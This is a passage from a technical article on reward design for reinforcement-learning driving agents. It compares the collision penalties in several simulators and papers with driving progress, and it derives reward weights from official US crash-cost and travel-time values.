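The Farama Foundation's documentation justifies the step with the claim that "the optimal policy is invariant by scaling and shifting rewards". Scaling is harmless, but shifting is harmless only if every episode has the same number of steps or never ends. When a crash cuts an episode short, a constant added to each step becomes a bonus for surviving. Here the bonus happens to push the reward in a sensible direction. The indifference point is 0.467, and the break-even distance is 1.65 kilometres per collision, based on the 1.2 kilometres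 that the car covers in 40 seconds.

That figure also depends on whether a crash ends the episode and on the discount factor, neither of which is part of the reward formula. If a crash did not end the episode, the car would lose about one step's reward and drive on, and it would earn more than a parked car as long as it crashed less than once every 110 metres or so. The earlier result that discounting doesn't affect the choice between driving and parking assumed that a parked car earns nothing, but in highway-env it earns 0.73 points a second. On a drive with no fixed end, the break-even distance between crashes is about 0.44 kilometres at γ = 0.8 and 8.3 kilometres at γ = 0.99. A researcher who switches between these discount factors to stabilise training therefore also changes the break-even crash rate by a factor of almost 20.

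A car may not be able to park on a simulated highway, but every speed up to 20 metres per second earns the same as standing still, so the table's comparison with a parked car holds equally for a slow car.

Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill (2025) replaced highway-env's default reward with their own in *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, which trains a car to get out from behind slow vehicles. The reward at each step is a weighted average of terms for speed, steering and lane-keeping, and it comes to 0.97 at the ideal speed of 15 metres per second. An accident gives −10 and ends the episode, so the penalty cancels the reward from about ten steps of good driving.

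It is unclear how long ten steps last. Zhang and colleagues state that the lower-level controller acts twice a second, so ten steps would take 5 seconds and one collision would be worth 77 metres. But their 25-step test drives covered 332 metres at an average of 13.4 metres per second, which takes about 25 seconds. If each step lasts one second, a collision is worth about 155 metres.

Stopping on the highway also counts as an accident, which is reasonable for highways. But a parked car then scores −10, the same as a car that crashes at once, so a car that drives well for a while and then crashes always scores higher. If the parked car scored zero instead, a car that crashed halfway would still score higher on any drive longer than about 21 steps.

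### Rewards for reaching a goal

The rewards discussed so far give points during the drive, but the simulated cars that Cornelisse and colleagues trained by self-play earn points only for arriving. Each car starts from a recorded position in real traffic and has to reach the place where the recorded road user was nine seconds later. It earns 1 point for getting within 2 metres of that place, and loses 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road.

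A car can keep driving after a collision, so a trip with one collision can still reach the goal and score 0.25 in total. A parked car scores 0, as long as nobody drives into it. A car could therefore hit something on every trip and still score higher than one that never moved. It breaks even at one collision per three-quarters of a trip, or about 68 metres if a trip is 90 metres long (nine seconds at 10 metres per second). If the collision stops the car for good, the score is −0.75, which is worse than parking, and the break-even distance rises to 1.25 trips, or 113 metres.

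The collision risk this reward accepts depends on whether the car can wait and still meet the deadline. Reaching the goal is worth the same after five seconds as after nine, so without discounting, a car with time to spare gets the same reward if it waits for a safer gap, and even a tiny collision risk makes waiting the better choice. Once waiting would make the car miss the deadline, it would lose the whole point for reaching the goal. Driving on into a certain collision then yields 0.25 and waiting yields nothing, so the reward favors the crash.

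Discounting complicates this a little. At an illustrative γ of 0.99, a goal nine seconds away is worth 0.40 at the start of the trip, and a collision halfway there subtracts 0.48, so a trip with that collision would be slightly worse than staying put.

These cars are meant to be simulated traffic for testing self-driving systems, and Cornelisse and colleagues want to be able to tune how often they crash. Their measure of success is also stricter than the reward, since it counts a scene as solved only if every car arrives without colliding or leaving the road. So 0.75 is best read as a training setting that worked.

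PufferDrive, a faster simulator built for self-play, uses nearly the same design with a higher penalty. Documentation from its publisher, Emerge Lab, lists −1 for a vehicle collision, −1 for leaving the road and +1 for reaching the goal. A car that collides once and still reaches the goal therefore scores zero, the same as the parked car. In one mode, cars reappear after reaching a goal and earn only 0.25 for each later one, so a collision from then on cancels the reward from four of those later goals.

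Emerge Lab lists the penalties under rewards per step, but the list alone doesn't show whether the simulator applies the collision penalty at every step in which two cars overlap. If it does, the penalty for a half-second contact would be 5 points instead of 1, which would change the exchange rate more than any plausible error in the trip length.

One mode also has a small penalty for abrupt driving, 0.0002 times the change in speed per second. At ten steps a second, braking hard for two seconds, at 4 metres per second squared, loses 0.016 points. If braking doesn't make the car miss its goal, it raises the expected reward once it cuts the collision risk by more than 1.6 percentage points. The comparable threshold for a two-second stop in CIRL was 68 percentage points. CIRL's threshold is higher, even though its printed collision penalty is 100 rather than 1, because it also rewards speed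 ten times a second and a braking car loses some of that reward.

### One agent with many exchange rates

Self-play needs variety, because a car that has only met careful drivers may not cope with careless ones. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, create variety by drawing each simulated car's reward weights at random at the start of a drive. Each car receives its weights as an input, so a single network learns to drive under all of them. The researchers trained the network on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to run it on a real vehicle.

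The reward for progress is fixed. A car earns 0.25 for each waypoint, and it has up to eight of them, spaced on average five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision with another vehicle costs

C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the car's own speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. Dividing the penalty by the value of a waypoint and multiplying by five seconds gives the exchange rate in driving time, which is 20 × C × (1 + 0.1v) seconds. At 50 km/h that comes to about 48 seconds times C.

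A collision ends the car's drive if C is 0.5 or more; otherwise the car continues. The last column of the next table gives the score of a car with eight waypoints that collides at 50 km/h after the fourth, compared with about 0 for a parked car.

| C | Driving time worth one collision | Distance | Drive ends? | Score with a crash halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 seconds | 66 m | No | 1.76 |
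| 0.25 | 12 seconds | 166 m | No | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 24 seconds | 332 m | Yes | −0.19 |
| 1 | 48 seconds | 664 m | Yes | −1.39 |

At this speed, a trip with a crash scores higher than staying parked for the half of the cars with C below 0.5, and lower for the rest. Most of this difference comes from the ending rule, because a car just under the threshold keeps the last four waypoints and a car just over it loses them. At 1 metre per second, the penalty is less than half as large, and the interrupted trip scores higher than parking for about nine cars in ten.

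The rates in the table count only the printed penalty, not the future reward a car loses when its drive ends, which is worth about 10 seconds of driving at γ = 0.99. Sisask and colleagues also include small rewards for moving, keeping to the lane centre and pointing the right way. At their highest, these raise a car's reward per second by about a tenth and shorten the distances by roughly as much.

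About one car in ten draws a C so low that a collision at 50 km/h reduces its reward less than missing a single waypoint. This is deliberate, because Sisask and colleagues want some drivers who largely ignore collisions and others who avoid them no matter what. Even the most careful cars fall short of the second description, because C never exceeds 1, and at that value 48 seconds of progress still offsets a collision at 50 km/h. They tested the trained network with the collision weight at its maximum, so the strictest row is the right one for judging its driving.

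The formula does not account for fault. A car rammed from behind receives a penalty based on its own speed, and a stationary car receives a penalty of C. A parked car is therefore less certain to get zero reward in self-play than in the earlier examples, and careful cars have a reason to keep away from careless ones.

Sisask and colleagues took this approach from Gigaflow, a larger self-play project whose cars, by their account, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Their numbers may not match Gigaflow's, because they changed the map, the network and the traffic lights, and found the Gigaflow article contradictory about how its reward works at stop lines. If Gigaflow's collision weights are of the same order of magnitude as theirs, its cars drove millions of times farther between incidents than the reward required.

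### Penalties that depend on who gets hit

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) subtract 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. They give 25 points for arriving, and at each step up to 0.7 for holding a desired speed and 0.1 for progress. They trained in MetaDrive with recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Dataset.

The car earns 0.8 points per metre if the desired speed is 10 metres per second, each 0.1-second step counts once, and progress is measured in metres.

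| Collision with | Penalty alone | Penalty and lost arrival bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle | 10 points, 13 m | 35 points, 44 m |
| A pedestrian or cyclist | 15 points, 19 m | 40 points, 50 m |

The printed penalty for hitting a pedestrian is one and a half times the penalty for hitting a car. Either crash also forfeits the arrival bonus, and including that loss lowers the ratio to 1.14. Including the lost reward for the remaining metres of the trip would lower it further. A designer who wants the type of victim to affect driving has to make the difference in penalties large compared with the other rewards a crash forfeits.

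The ratio of 1.5 agrees fairly well with Li and Okhrin's own formula for harm, though it is unclear whether they derived it that way. In the formula, harm rises with the change in speed that each party suffers, and so depends on their masses. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car hits either a stationary car of the same weight or a 75-kilogram pedestrian. With speeds in metres per second and the formula's value for side impacts, the total harm to both parties is 1.3 times as high in the pedestrian collision at 10 metres per second and 1.6 times as high at 15. If only the harm to the person or car that gets hit is counted, the ratio is between 2 and 3.

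The off-road penalty is harder to defend. A car loses 15 points for leaving the road, the same as for hitting a pedestrian and 5 more than for hitting another vehicle, even when leaving the road is the only way to avoid the collision. Highway-env's default is better because leaving the road doesn't end the drive and only cancels the reward for the seconds spent off it.

The weights set the full penalty for a collision only in the version Li and Okhrin call the standard mode, which they trained on this reward alone. Their main version must also keep a separate measure of risk to all road users below a limit, and that limit discourages dangerous driving long before any contact.

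Other simulators let users set the penalty according to who or what the vehicle hits. The reward code in MetaUrban's documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* has separate penalties for hitting a vehicle, an object, a human and a building. Each penalty overwrites the reward for that step instead of adding to it, and the code checks for a building after it checks for a human, so a vehicle that hits both in the same step receives only the building penalty. The code checks for arrival last, so a vehicle that hits someone in the same step that it reaches its destination gets the success reward and no penalty. Such coincidences must be rare, but nobody would choose the tradeoffs they create.

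### One penalty for a whole segment of driving

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, train a planner from recorded drives, without a simulator. The planner commits to driving in 3.2-second segments. If a segment contains a collision, or the vehicle strays more than 0.5 metres outside the drivable area, the whole segment scores −5 and the algorithm counts no reward after it. Otherwise the segment earns up to 1 point for progress per 0.1-second step. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

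A clean segment at the speed limit earns 27.5 points after discounting, so a crash reduces the total for that segment by 32.5 points. The vehicle also loses everything it would have earned later. In total, a collision loses at most 105 points, or 10.5 seconds of driving, and the printed −5 penalty accounts for half a second of that. The result is almost the same as for the reward by Toromanoff and colleagues, which had the same discount factor and step length.

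Driving can beat parking at a far higher crash rate, again because a parked vehicle has no future reward to lose. A vehicle that completes one segment without a collision and then crashes still scores higher than one that stands still. Driving and parking break even at one collision about every 3.7 seconds, or 51 metres at 50 km/h.

At the effective collision penalty, a two-second stop is worthwhile if it avoids a collision risk of more than 17 per cent. The true threshold is probably lower, because Selim and colleagues multiply the progress reward by several factors between 0.1 and 1, one of which falls as the projected time to a collision drops from 3 seconds to 0.5. A vehicle that keeps approaching an obstacle loses most of its progress reward before any collision, and it incurs a further penalty once the projected time falls below 0.95 seconds. They also penalise the planner for departing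 from what the recorded drivers did, which limits how far it can exploit a low collision penalty. This matters more than usual because they later ran the planner on a full-size truck on a test track.

### Have the rates moved since 2020?

The table compares the rewards, with distances for goal rewards based on a 90-metre trip. A parked car scores zero under every reward except those of highway-env and Zhang and colleagues.

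| Reward | Distance worth one collision | Crash halfway, against a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive default | 5 m, or 14 m with lost bonus | Higher |
| highway-env without rescaling | 60 m | Higher |
| highway-env default, if a crash ends the episode | 1.65 km | Lower |
| Zhang and colleagues | 77 to 155 m | Higher |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 68 m | Higher if the car still arrives, otherwise lower |
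| PufferDrive documentation | 90 m | Equal if the car still arrives, otherwise lower |
| Sisask and colleagues, C = 0.1 | 66 m | Higher |
| Sisask and colleagues, C = 1 | 664 m | Lower |
| Li and Okhrin, vehicle | 13 m, or 44 m with lost bonus | Higher |
| Li and Okhrin, pedestrian | 19 m, or 50 m with lost bonus | Higher |
| Selim and colleagues | 51 m | Higher |

The typical driving distance that offsets a collision has grown. It was 7 metres or less for five of the nine rewards in the 2017–2020 survey, and is between 50 and 150 metres for most of the newer ones. The distance for the strictest reward has hardly changed, from 1.02 kilometres then to 1.65 now. Neither group is a random sample, and differences of two or three times mean little given the assumptions about speeds and trip lengths.

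The growth comes mostly from how the cars earn their points, since a reward for each goal or waypoint adds up far more slowly than one for speed at every step. MetaDrive, which still rewards driving step by step, has a rate within the range of the old rewards. Higher penalties don't explain the growth, because none of the rewards in the table subtracts more than 15 points for a collision, and several of the old ones subtracted 10 or 100.

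Compared with human driving, the change is negligible. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one crash every 24,800 kilometres for human drivers in San Francisco, a much higher crash rate than the national figures. The strictest reward in the table still accepts collisions about 15,000 times as often as these drivers crash.

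## Checking whether trained drivers behave as the weights say

The distances calculated so far are how far a car must drive between crashes to score the same as a parked one. They don't predict how often a trained car will crash. Sisask and colleagues tested their self-play networks with the collision weight at its maximum, where a collision at 50 km/h cancels the reward for about 660 metres of driving. On three sets of CARLA routes, the better network hit other vehicles 0.02 to 0.10 times per kilometre, assuming the counts use the CARLA leaderboard's usual unit. That is one collision every 10 to 50 kilometres, or 15 to 75 times the 660-metre break-even distance.

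### Why the two rates differ

A car loses future reward when a crash ends its drive, but this loss explains little of the gap. For Sisask's cars, it adds only about 10 seconds' worth of driving reward to a crash penalty of 48 seconds' worth.

A bigger reason is probably that safe driving and fast driving often coincide. The weights matter only when the two conflict, as when the car could save a few seconds by pulling out in front of a lorry. For most of a drive, a crash gains the car nothing and stops its progress. In the tests reported in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, the cars that collided least at the lowest traffic density also completed more of their routes (79 per cent against 72) and drove slightly faster.

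Training also stops short of the best policy, which can raise or lower the crash rate. Sisask's two networks learned from the same rewards for about the same time on the same hardware, but the simpler one hit vehicles 2.5 to 8 times as often, depending on the set of routes. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained simulated cars to recover from a skid without hitting obstacles. With the same reward, a standard learning algorithm succeeded on 19.0 per cent of 500 test drives, while their own algorithm, which also learned from recorded human attempts, succeeded on 81.8 per cent.

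Even a single network can have very different rates of two failures that are penalised equally. Sisask and colleagues penalise hitting the road border and hitting a vehicle by the same formula, with the same maximum weight. On one set of CARLA routes, the better network left the road 0.72 times per kilometre and hit vehicles 0.02 times. CARLA's maps were new to the network, and CARLA may define leaving the road differently, but the weights clearly don't explain the 36-fold difference.

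When a trained car crashes too often, the cause could be the reward or the training. Knox and colleagues found the two hard to separate in most of the shaped-reward papers they studied closely, because only three of the eight reported the return that their trained cars earned. That return is useful when it can be compared with a safer driver's return under the same reward. If the crashing car earns more, as in the left-turn tests with blocked views, the reward is at fault. If it earns less, better training could fix the problem. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, made a similar comparison by computing the best possible policy for a simplified motorway. That method works only for small problems, and they had to assume that all the other cars kept a constant speed.

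### Experiments that change the weights

Sisask's randomised weights provide the most direct measurement, because a single network drives under many collision penalties. The researchers recorded collisions over the last tenth of the better network's training. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 made up a tenth of the traffic, so about 1 per cent of pairs consisted of two such cars, but these pairs accounted for 8 per cent of collisions. In 49 per cent of collisions, one of the cars had a weight below 0.1.

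If the 49 per cent includes the pairs in which both cars had a low weight, a pair with one low-weight car collided about 3.6 times as often as a pair with none, and a pair with two collided about 13 times as often. The average penalty in the low group is an eleventh of that in the rest, so one driver's crash rate changed by a much smaller factor than its penalty did. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision is a joint effort, which limits what one careful driver can achieve.

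Cars with a very low weight on hitting the road border left the road more often, but above 0.25 the frequency was the same at every weight. Sisask and colleagues think this is because a car gains little by hitting the border. The frequency didn't fall at 0.5, although from that weight upwards hitting the border ends the drive and forfeits the remaining waypoints. For collisions between vehicles, the penalty and the ending rule also change together, so the data can't fully separate their effects.

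Lee and Kong varied their weights one at a time, trained a car under each changed setting, and tested it on 100 drives. In their simulator, a car enters a slippery three-lane road at 70 km/h, and a sideways push to its rear wheels starts a skid. Up to two obstacles stand 30 to 70 metres ahead. The car succeeds if it regains grip without spinning, leaving the road or hitting anything.

| Term | Lower weight | Original weight | Higher weight |
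|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from obstacles and road edges | 78% (0.4) | 81.8% (0.8) | 65% (1.2) |
| Progress | 59% (0.1) | 81.8% (0.2) | 73% (0.3) |
| Stability, comfort and keeping to the original path | 38% (0.1) | 81.8% (0.2) | 66% (0.3) |

Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 cut the success rate from 81.8 to 65 per cent. With 100 drives, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so this drop is probably real, while the drop to 78 per cent at the lower weight could be due to chance. Lee and Kong suggest that too high a safety weight makes the car overcautious while recovering from the skid.

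Another possible explanation is that raising the "safety" weight made the crash penalty smaller relative to the distance term, which is the term the weight applies to. The distance term adds points at each of 20 steps a second whenever the nearest obstacle or road edge is more than 5 metres away, while the penalty for a crash stayed at 50 throughout. Raising the weight by half therefore reduced by a third the number of seconds of driving with that much clearance needed to offset a crash.

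The experiment also had almost no room to show an improvement. Lee and Kong judged that 87 of the 91 failures at the original weights were unavoidable because an obstacle blocked the path of the skid, so the highest possible success rate on that set of drives was about 82.6 per cent.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* reports a gain from adding a risk term to the reward rather than changing a weight. The researchers trained cars to cross CARLA intersections without traffic lights and tested them at three intersections not used in training. The risk term deducts points at every step when a car is too close to another vehicle or an obstacle, taking into account how far both could travel before stopping if one braked late. The collision penalty was the same for every car. The fall from 42.5 to 35.5 per cent mentioned earlier came from terms for driving style and comfort, before the researchers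 added the risk term. The table shows the effect of the risk term alone, as a percentage of test drives.

| Traffic density | Collided, without and with risk term | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5 → 19.6 | 0.2 → 7.3 | 64.0 → 73.1 |
| 0.75 | 53.9 → 30.5 | 0.1 → 8.9 | 45.5 → 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 62.7 → 38.8 | 0.0 → 12.8 | 36.3 → 48.4 |

The published summary gives an average reduction in collisions of 21 per cent. That figure matches the average drop in percentage points, which is about 42 per cent of the original collisions. But exits from the road rose by almost 10 points on average, so the success rate improved by only 12 points.

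Those exits would be hard to predict from the printed penalties, because leaving the road always loses 50 points, whereas a collision at 3 metres per second, roughly the cars' average speed, loses about 38. The cars probably left the road more often because the risk term rewarded them at every step for keeping away from other vehicles. The researchers call the increase in exits a necessary trade-off. The collision rate fell by two-fifths with no change to the collision penalty, so that penalty alone is a poor guide to the result.

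Some newer systems let the passenger adjust the weights after training. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained one network in CARLA that takes preference weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness as inputs. Over 480 test drives, average speed rose with the speed weight and fell with the comfort weight, while jerk rose with the aggressiveness weight.

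The collision penalty sits in a separate core reward that the passenger can't change, but the speed weight still affects how that penalty trades off against progress. A higher speed weight gives the car more points per second, so the same penalty offsets fewer seconds of driving. A sporty setting could therefore lead to more crashes. Surmann and colleagues report that collision avoidance held up, but they average the collision rates over all 540 combinations of preferences they sampled. The standard deviation of the vehicle collision rate was also slightly larger than its mean, so a moderate difference between a comfortable and a sporty setting would be hard to detect without many more drives.

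### The case against realistic penalties

Of these four experiments, only Sisask's changed the collision penalty itself, and even its highest value was tiny next to what human crash rates imply. A realistic penalty would be so high that a beginner might learn to stay parked. In the running example, with 10 points per kilometre, a break-even distance of 80,000 kilometres (the average distance humans drive between crashes of any kind) requires a penalty of 800,000 points. A beginner that crashes every kilometre loses 800,000 points for every 10 it earns. Even after improving to one crash every 1,000 kilometres, it loses 80 times as much as it earns.

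Parking is then the right choice for that driver under that reward, and an algorithm that settles on it has learned correctly. But a parked car gathers no driving experience, so the algorithm never learns to drive well enough for setting off to earn more reward than parking. Makantasis and colleagues warn that too small a weight on reaching the desired speed could also leave the car standing still.

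Their own weights, chosen by trial and error, instead strongly favour keeping to the desired speed over avoiding collisions. The smallest penalty for a collision, which they define as coming closer than a minimum safe distance, is 21 points. Each second, the car also loses half the square of the gap between its speed and its desired speed. If speeds are in metres per second, driving 6.5 metres per second too slowly for one second loses about as many points as that collision.

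Knox and colleagues agree that a heavy penalty can trap a learner in this way, but they deny that this justifies a lenient reward. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well enough, or raising the penalty in stages. The lower early penalties are temporary, so the true reward still determines which policy is best at the end.

They add that no single lenient weight would work throughout training, because whether a penalty discourages collisions without discouraging driving depends on how well the car currently drives. By the break-even formula, the penalty in the running example should stay below 10 points times the average number of kilometres between crashes. That limit is 10 points for a car that crashes every kilometre and 10,000 points for one that crashes every 1,000 kilometres. If the designer raises the penalty too quickly, the car may go back to parking. If the car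 never gets beyond 1,000 kilometres between crashes, the final reward will correctly show that it should not be on the road.

Knox and colleagues argue for this reply but do not test it with an experiment, and the studies above test parts of it only indirectly. Lee and Kong's results suggest that the first approach depends on how competent the starting policy is. They recorded 200 drives by a person who succeeded about 15 per cent of the time on unfamiliar set-ups. A network that only copied those drives succeeded on 0.4 per cent of tests. Lee and Kong argue that when the demonstrations are this poor, a car that starts by learning from them must unlearn bad habits before it can improve. Their successful algorithm copied a human action only when it estimated that action to be better than the network's own. Every case used the same 50-point crash penalty, so these results do not show whether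 a good start would let a car learn under a realistic penalty.

Sisask's method resembles the second approach, but uses the low and high penalties at the same time. Cars with low collision penalties keep driving and gather experience, and the network that learns from them also drives the cars with high penalties. This may be why the high-penalty cars still move, but checking this would require training a second network at the highest weight only. Even at that weight, the penalty for a collision is smaller than the reward for a kilometre of driving, so the penalties would need to be about 100,000 times as high to reach the human rate.

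### Large penalties on rare events

A competent driver creates a different problem because it hardly ever crashes. Suppose a car crashes with probability p on each trip and loses C points when it does. The average loss per trip is pC, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the loss varies between trips, is about C√p.

On 5-kilometre trips, a car that crashes once every 80,000 kilometres crashes on one trip in 16,000. With a crash penalty of 800,000 points, it loses an average of 50 points per trip, which is what the trip earns. The standard deviation of that loss is about 6,300 points. With a penalty of 100 points, the standard deviation would be 0.8 points.

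A learning algorithm estimates average returns from batches of trips. About 94 per cent of batches of 1,000 such trips contain no crash, and their average return is 50 points per trip. Most of the other batches contain one crash, which brings the average to −750. Almost every batch therefore makes the current way of driving look better than it is, while an occasional one makes it look disastrous. Small improvements in speed or comfort, worth a point or two per trip, are too small to detect amid this variation.

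Raising the penalty doesn't help the algorithm learn which manoeuvres are dangerous, because it doesn't produce more crashes to learn from. Whatever the penalty, the relative error of an estimated crash rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of crashes observed. An estimate to within 10 per cent takes about 100 crashes, or 8 million kilometres at the human crash rate. Telling apart two drivers whose crash rates differ by a tenth takes about 800 crashes for each driver, or 64 million kilometres, which is 146 years of non-stop driving at 50 km/h. Sisask's better network was trained on 57 years of driving, and the simpler one on 630.

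This problem grows as the car improves, because a beginner that crashes every kilometre supplies plenty of data and a better driver supplies less. If the penalty rises during training, the problem is worst in the final stages, when the penalty is closest to its true value.

Many algorithms learn from a memory of recent experience, which makes rare crashes even harder to learn from. The memory that Makantasis and colleagues used held 2,000 decisions made one second apart, or about 33 minutes of driving. At 20 metres per second that covers 40 kilometres, so a driver with the human crash rate would have a crash in memory about one time in 2,000. Their algorithm replays the most surprising experiences more often, but it can't replay a crash that isn't in memory. They conclude that no learned policy can guarantee collision-free driving, because some very rare events will never occur in training,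 and they add hand-written safety rules on top of the network.

Another remedy is to penalise something more common than a crash. Makantasis and colleagues count coming too close as a collision, and *Balancing Progress and Safety* uses a risk term that gives the car a signal at every step near another vehicle. The risk term also needs a weight. Its maximum penalty cancels the progress reward for one step at top speed, which sets a second exchange rate, between progress and close approaches.

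## Computing weights from crash costs and travel time

When governments decide whether to build a bypass or a bridge, they multiply the deaths it should prevent by a monetary value per death and the hours it should save by a value per hour, then add the results. Knox and colleagues suggest using the same values to set the weights in a driving reward. The collision penalty is then based on what collisions cost, and critics can identify which value they think is wrong.

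### Official values for lives, injuries and crashes

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the sum people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, page updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million as the current VSL, for 2025, and $11.6 million for 2020.

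The evidence comes from people's choices. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that safety matters in private decisions such as which job to take and which product to buy. Economists compare the wages of similar jobs with different death rates, and the extra pay for the riskier job shows how much workers want in return for the risk. USDOT settled on $9.1 million for 2012 and has since adjusted it only for prices and real incomes, so the 56 per cent rise to 2025 reflects no new evidence about how people weigh risk.

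Other countries use much lower values. In Australia, the Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026) gives A$5.9 million in 2025 dollars, or about US$3.8 million at an exchange rate of 65 cents. That is roughly a quarter of the American figure, and differences in income are far too small to explain the whole gap.

USDOT values injuries as fractions of the VSL. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, lists the fractions:

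| Injury | Fraction of VSL |
|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 |
| Moderate | 0.047 |
| Serious | 0.105 |
| Severe | 0.266 |
| Critical | 0.593 |
| Fatal | 1 |

Police officers at the roadside can't grade injuries this finely, so they use a coarser scale. Analysts estimate how the injuries in each police category divide among the medical grades. USDOT (2024) publishes the resulting values in 2023 dollars, with a VSL of $13.2 million. An incapacitating injury is valued at $1,254,700 and a possible injury at $118,000. The value for a person whom the police record as unhurt is $5,300 rather than zero, because some of these people turn out to have injuries.

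A comprehensive crash cost adds this value of lost life and health to the economic cost, which includes medical care, lost work, legal fees and repairs. A Massachusetts state document splits the federal figures for 2016 into these two parts. A fatal crash came to $1.7 million in economic cost and $9.6 million in lost life and health, so leaving out the second part would remove 85 per cent of the total. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries*, which counts only economic costs, gives $2.05 million for a death and $174,000 for a disabling injury in 2024.

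The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) puts the economic cost of US crashes in 2019 at $340 billion and the comprehensive cost at about $1.37 trillion. Americans drove roughly 3.3 trillion miles that year, so the comprehensive cost was about 42 cents a mile.

Crash costs also depend on the type of vehicle. USDOT values a damage-only crash at $9,500, but FMCSA's figure for trucks and buses is $49,261. Their figures for fatal crashes are much closer, at $14.8 million and $15.2 million, because the VSL makes up most of both.

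### Official values for travel time

The value of travel time is the amount travellers will pay to save an hour of travel. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* values personal time on local trips at half of hourly household income, with a range of 35 to 60 per cent for sensitivity tests. It values business time at the employee's full hourly cost, plus or minus 20 per cent.

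In 2023 dollars this gives $19.40 an hour for personal travel, $33.50 for business travel and $21.10 for the usual mix. Time spent waiting or standing counts double the personal rate, at $38.80. A robotaxi should therefore lose nearly twice as many points for each minute it keeps someone standing at the kerb as for each minute of delay with that person on board.

USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses $21.80 in 2024 dollars. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists its own figure of $16.45, in 2021 dollars, next to the federal one. In 2024 dollars, that is about $18.90, 13 per cent below the federal value.

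USDOT's 2026 slides also include a made-up example that uses both prices. Trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each at a level crossing where seven people have died in ten years. Each year, a bridge would save travel time worth $403,155 and prevent deaths valued at $9.59 million. Dividing the VSL by the hourly value of time gives the implied exchange rate, which at 2023 prices is about 626,000 person-hours per death, or 71 years of continuous travel for one person.

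### One crash in hours and kilometres

Let K be the cost of a crash, T the value of an hour to one person and n the number of people in the car. A delay of one hour costs nT, so one crash is worth

K / (nT) hours of delay

USDOT's average is 1.52 people per car, which makes nT equal to $32.07 at 2023 prices. The following calculations use 2023 prices because USDOT's 2024 guidance has a full set of values for 2023. The newer figures would hardly change the results, since the VSL and the value of time have risen by almost the same proportion.

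K depends on how bad the average crash is. Tefft's data, used earlier for human crash rates, put 28 per cent of drivers in police-reported crashes in one that injured someone. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*, a cost comparison from 2018, puts deaths at 0.54 per cent of human crashes. Using those shares for crashes as a whole gives

K = 0.0054 × $14,806,000 + 0.28 × $329,500 + 0.7146 × $9,500 ≈ $179,000

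Only one crash in 185 is fatal, but fatal crashes make up 45 per cent of this average. Damage-only crashes make up 4 per cent, although they are seven in ten of all crashes.

So an average police-reported crash costs as much as about 5,600 hours of delay, or 233 days. At an average speed of 50 km/h, a car covers 279,000 kilometres in that time.

However, that distance is a poor guide to what the driving is worth. At 50 km/h, a kilometre takes 64 cents' worth of the occupants' time. This is what they would pay to avoid spending the time, and it leaves out the value of reaching the destination. A fare comes closer to measuring that value, because the passenger gives up both the money and the time and still chooses to go. At an illustrative fare of $2 per kilometre, near the 70 cents per fifth of a mile that New York set for its yellow taxis in 2022, one average crash costs as much as about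 90,000 kilometres of driving is worth ($179,000/$2).

The table repeats both calculations for two other events. The "any contact" figures assume that police learn of only 3.3 of every 20.2 crashes that sensors record, and that the rest cost nothing.

| Event | Cost | Delay worth one event | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at a $2 fare | Human drivers, km per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | $29,000 | 910 hours | 46,000 km | 15,000 km | 80,000 |
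| Police-reported crash | $179,000 | 5,600 hours | 279,000 km | 90,000 km | 490,000 |
| Serious injury to a pedestrian | $1.25 million | 39,000 hours | 2 million km | 630,000 km | more than 4.7 million |

The human figure in the last row covers any injury to a pedestrian on the city streets where Waymo operates. Serious injuries are rarer, so human drivers go farther between them.

Human drivers pass all of these tests. At the $2 fare, they drive more than five times the break-even distance between crashes. The margin is smaller if the fare also has to cover running costs, which USDOT puts at $0.56 a mile, or 35 cents a kilometre. The break-even distance for a police-reported crash then rises to about 108,000 kilometres, close to the 112,000 that 16–17-year-olds drive between such crashes. The match is a coincidence of the chosen fare, but it suggests that the law's tolerance of teenage drivers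 isn't far out of line with official prices.

The cost of a contact is the least certain entry. The 2018 taxi study lists the severity of crashes involving early self-driving cars, 97 per cent of which caused only property damage. At USDOT's prices, that mix averages about $22,000 per crash, an eighth of the $179,000 average for human drivers. A $179,000 penalty for every contact would make the car far too cautious about scraping a bollard, while a $22,000 penalty would make it far too willing to risk hitting a pedestrian.

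### Money weights in a reward

These prices can be converted into weights for each step or metre of driving. The table assumes 0.1-second steps and 1.52 people in the car.

| Term | Official price (2023) | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|
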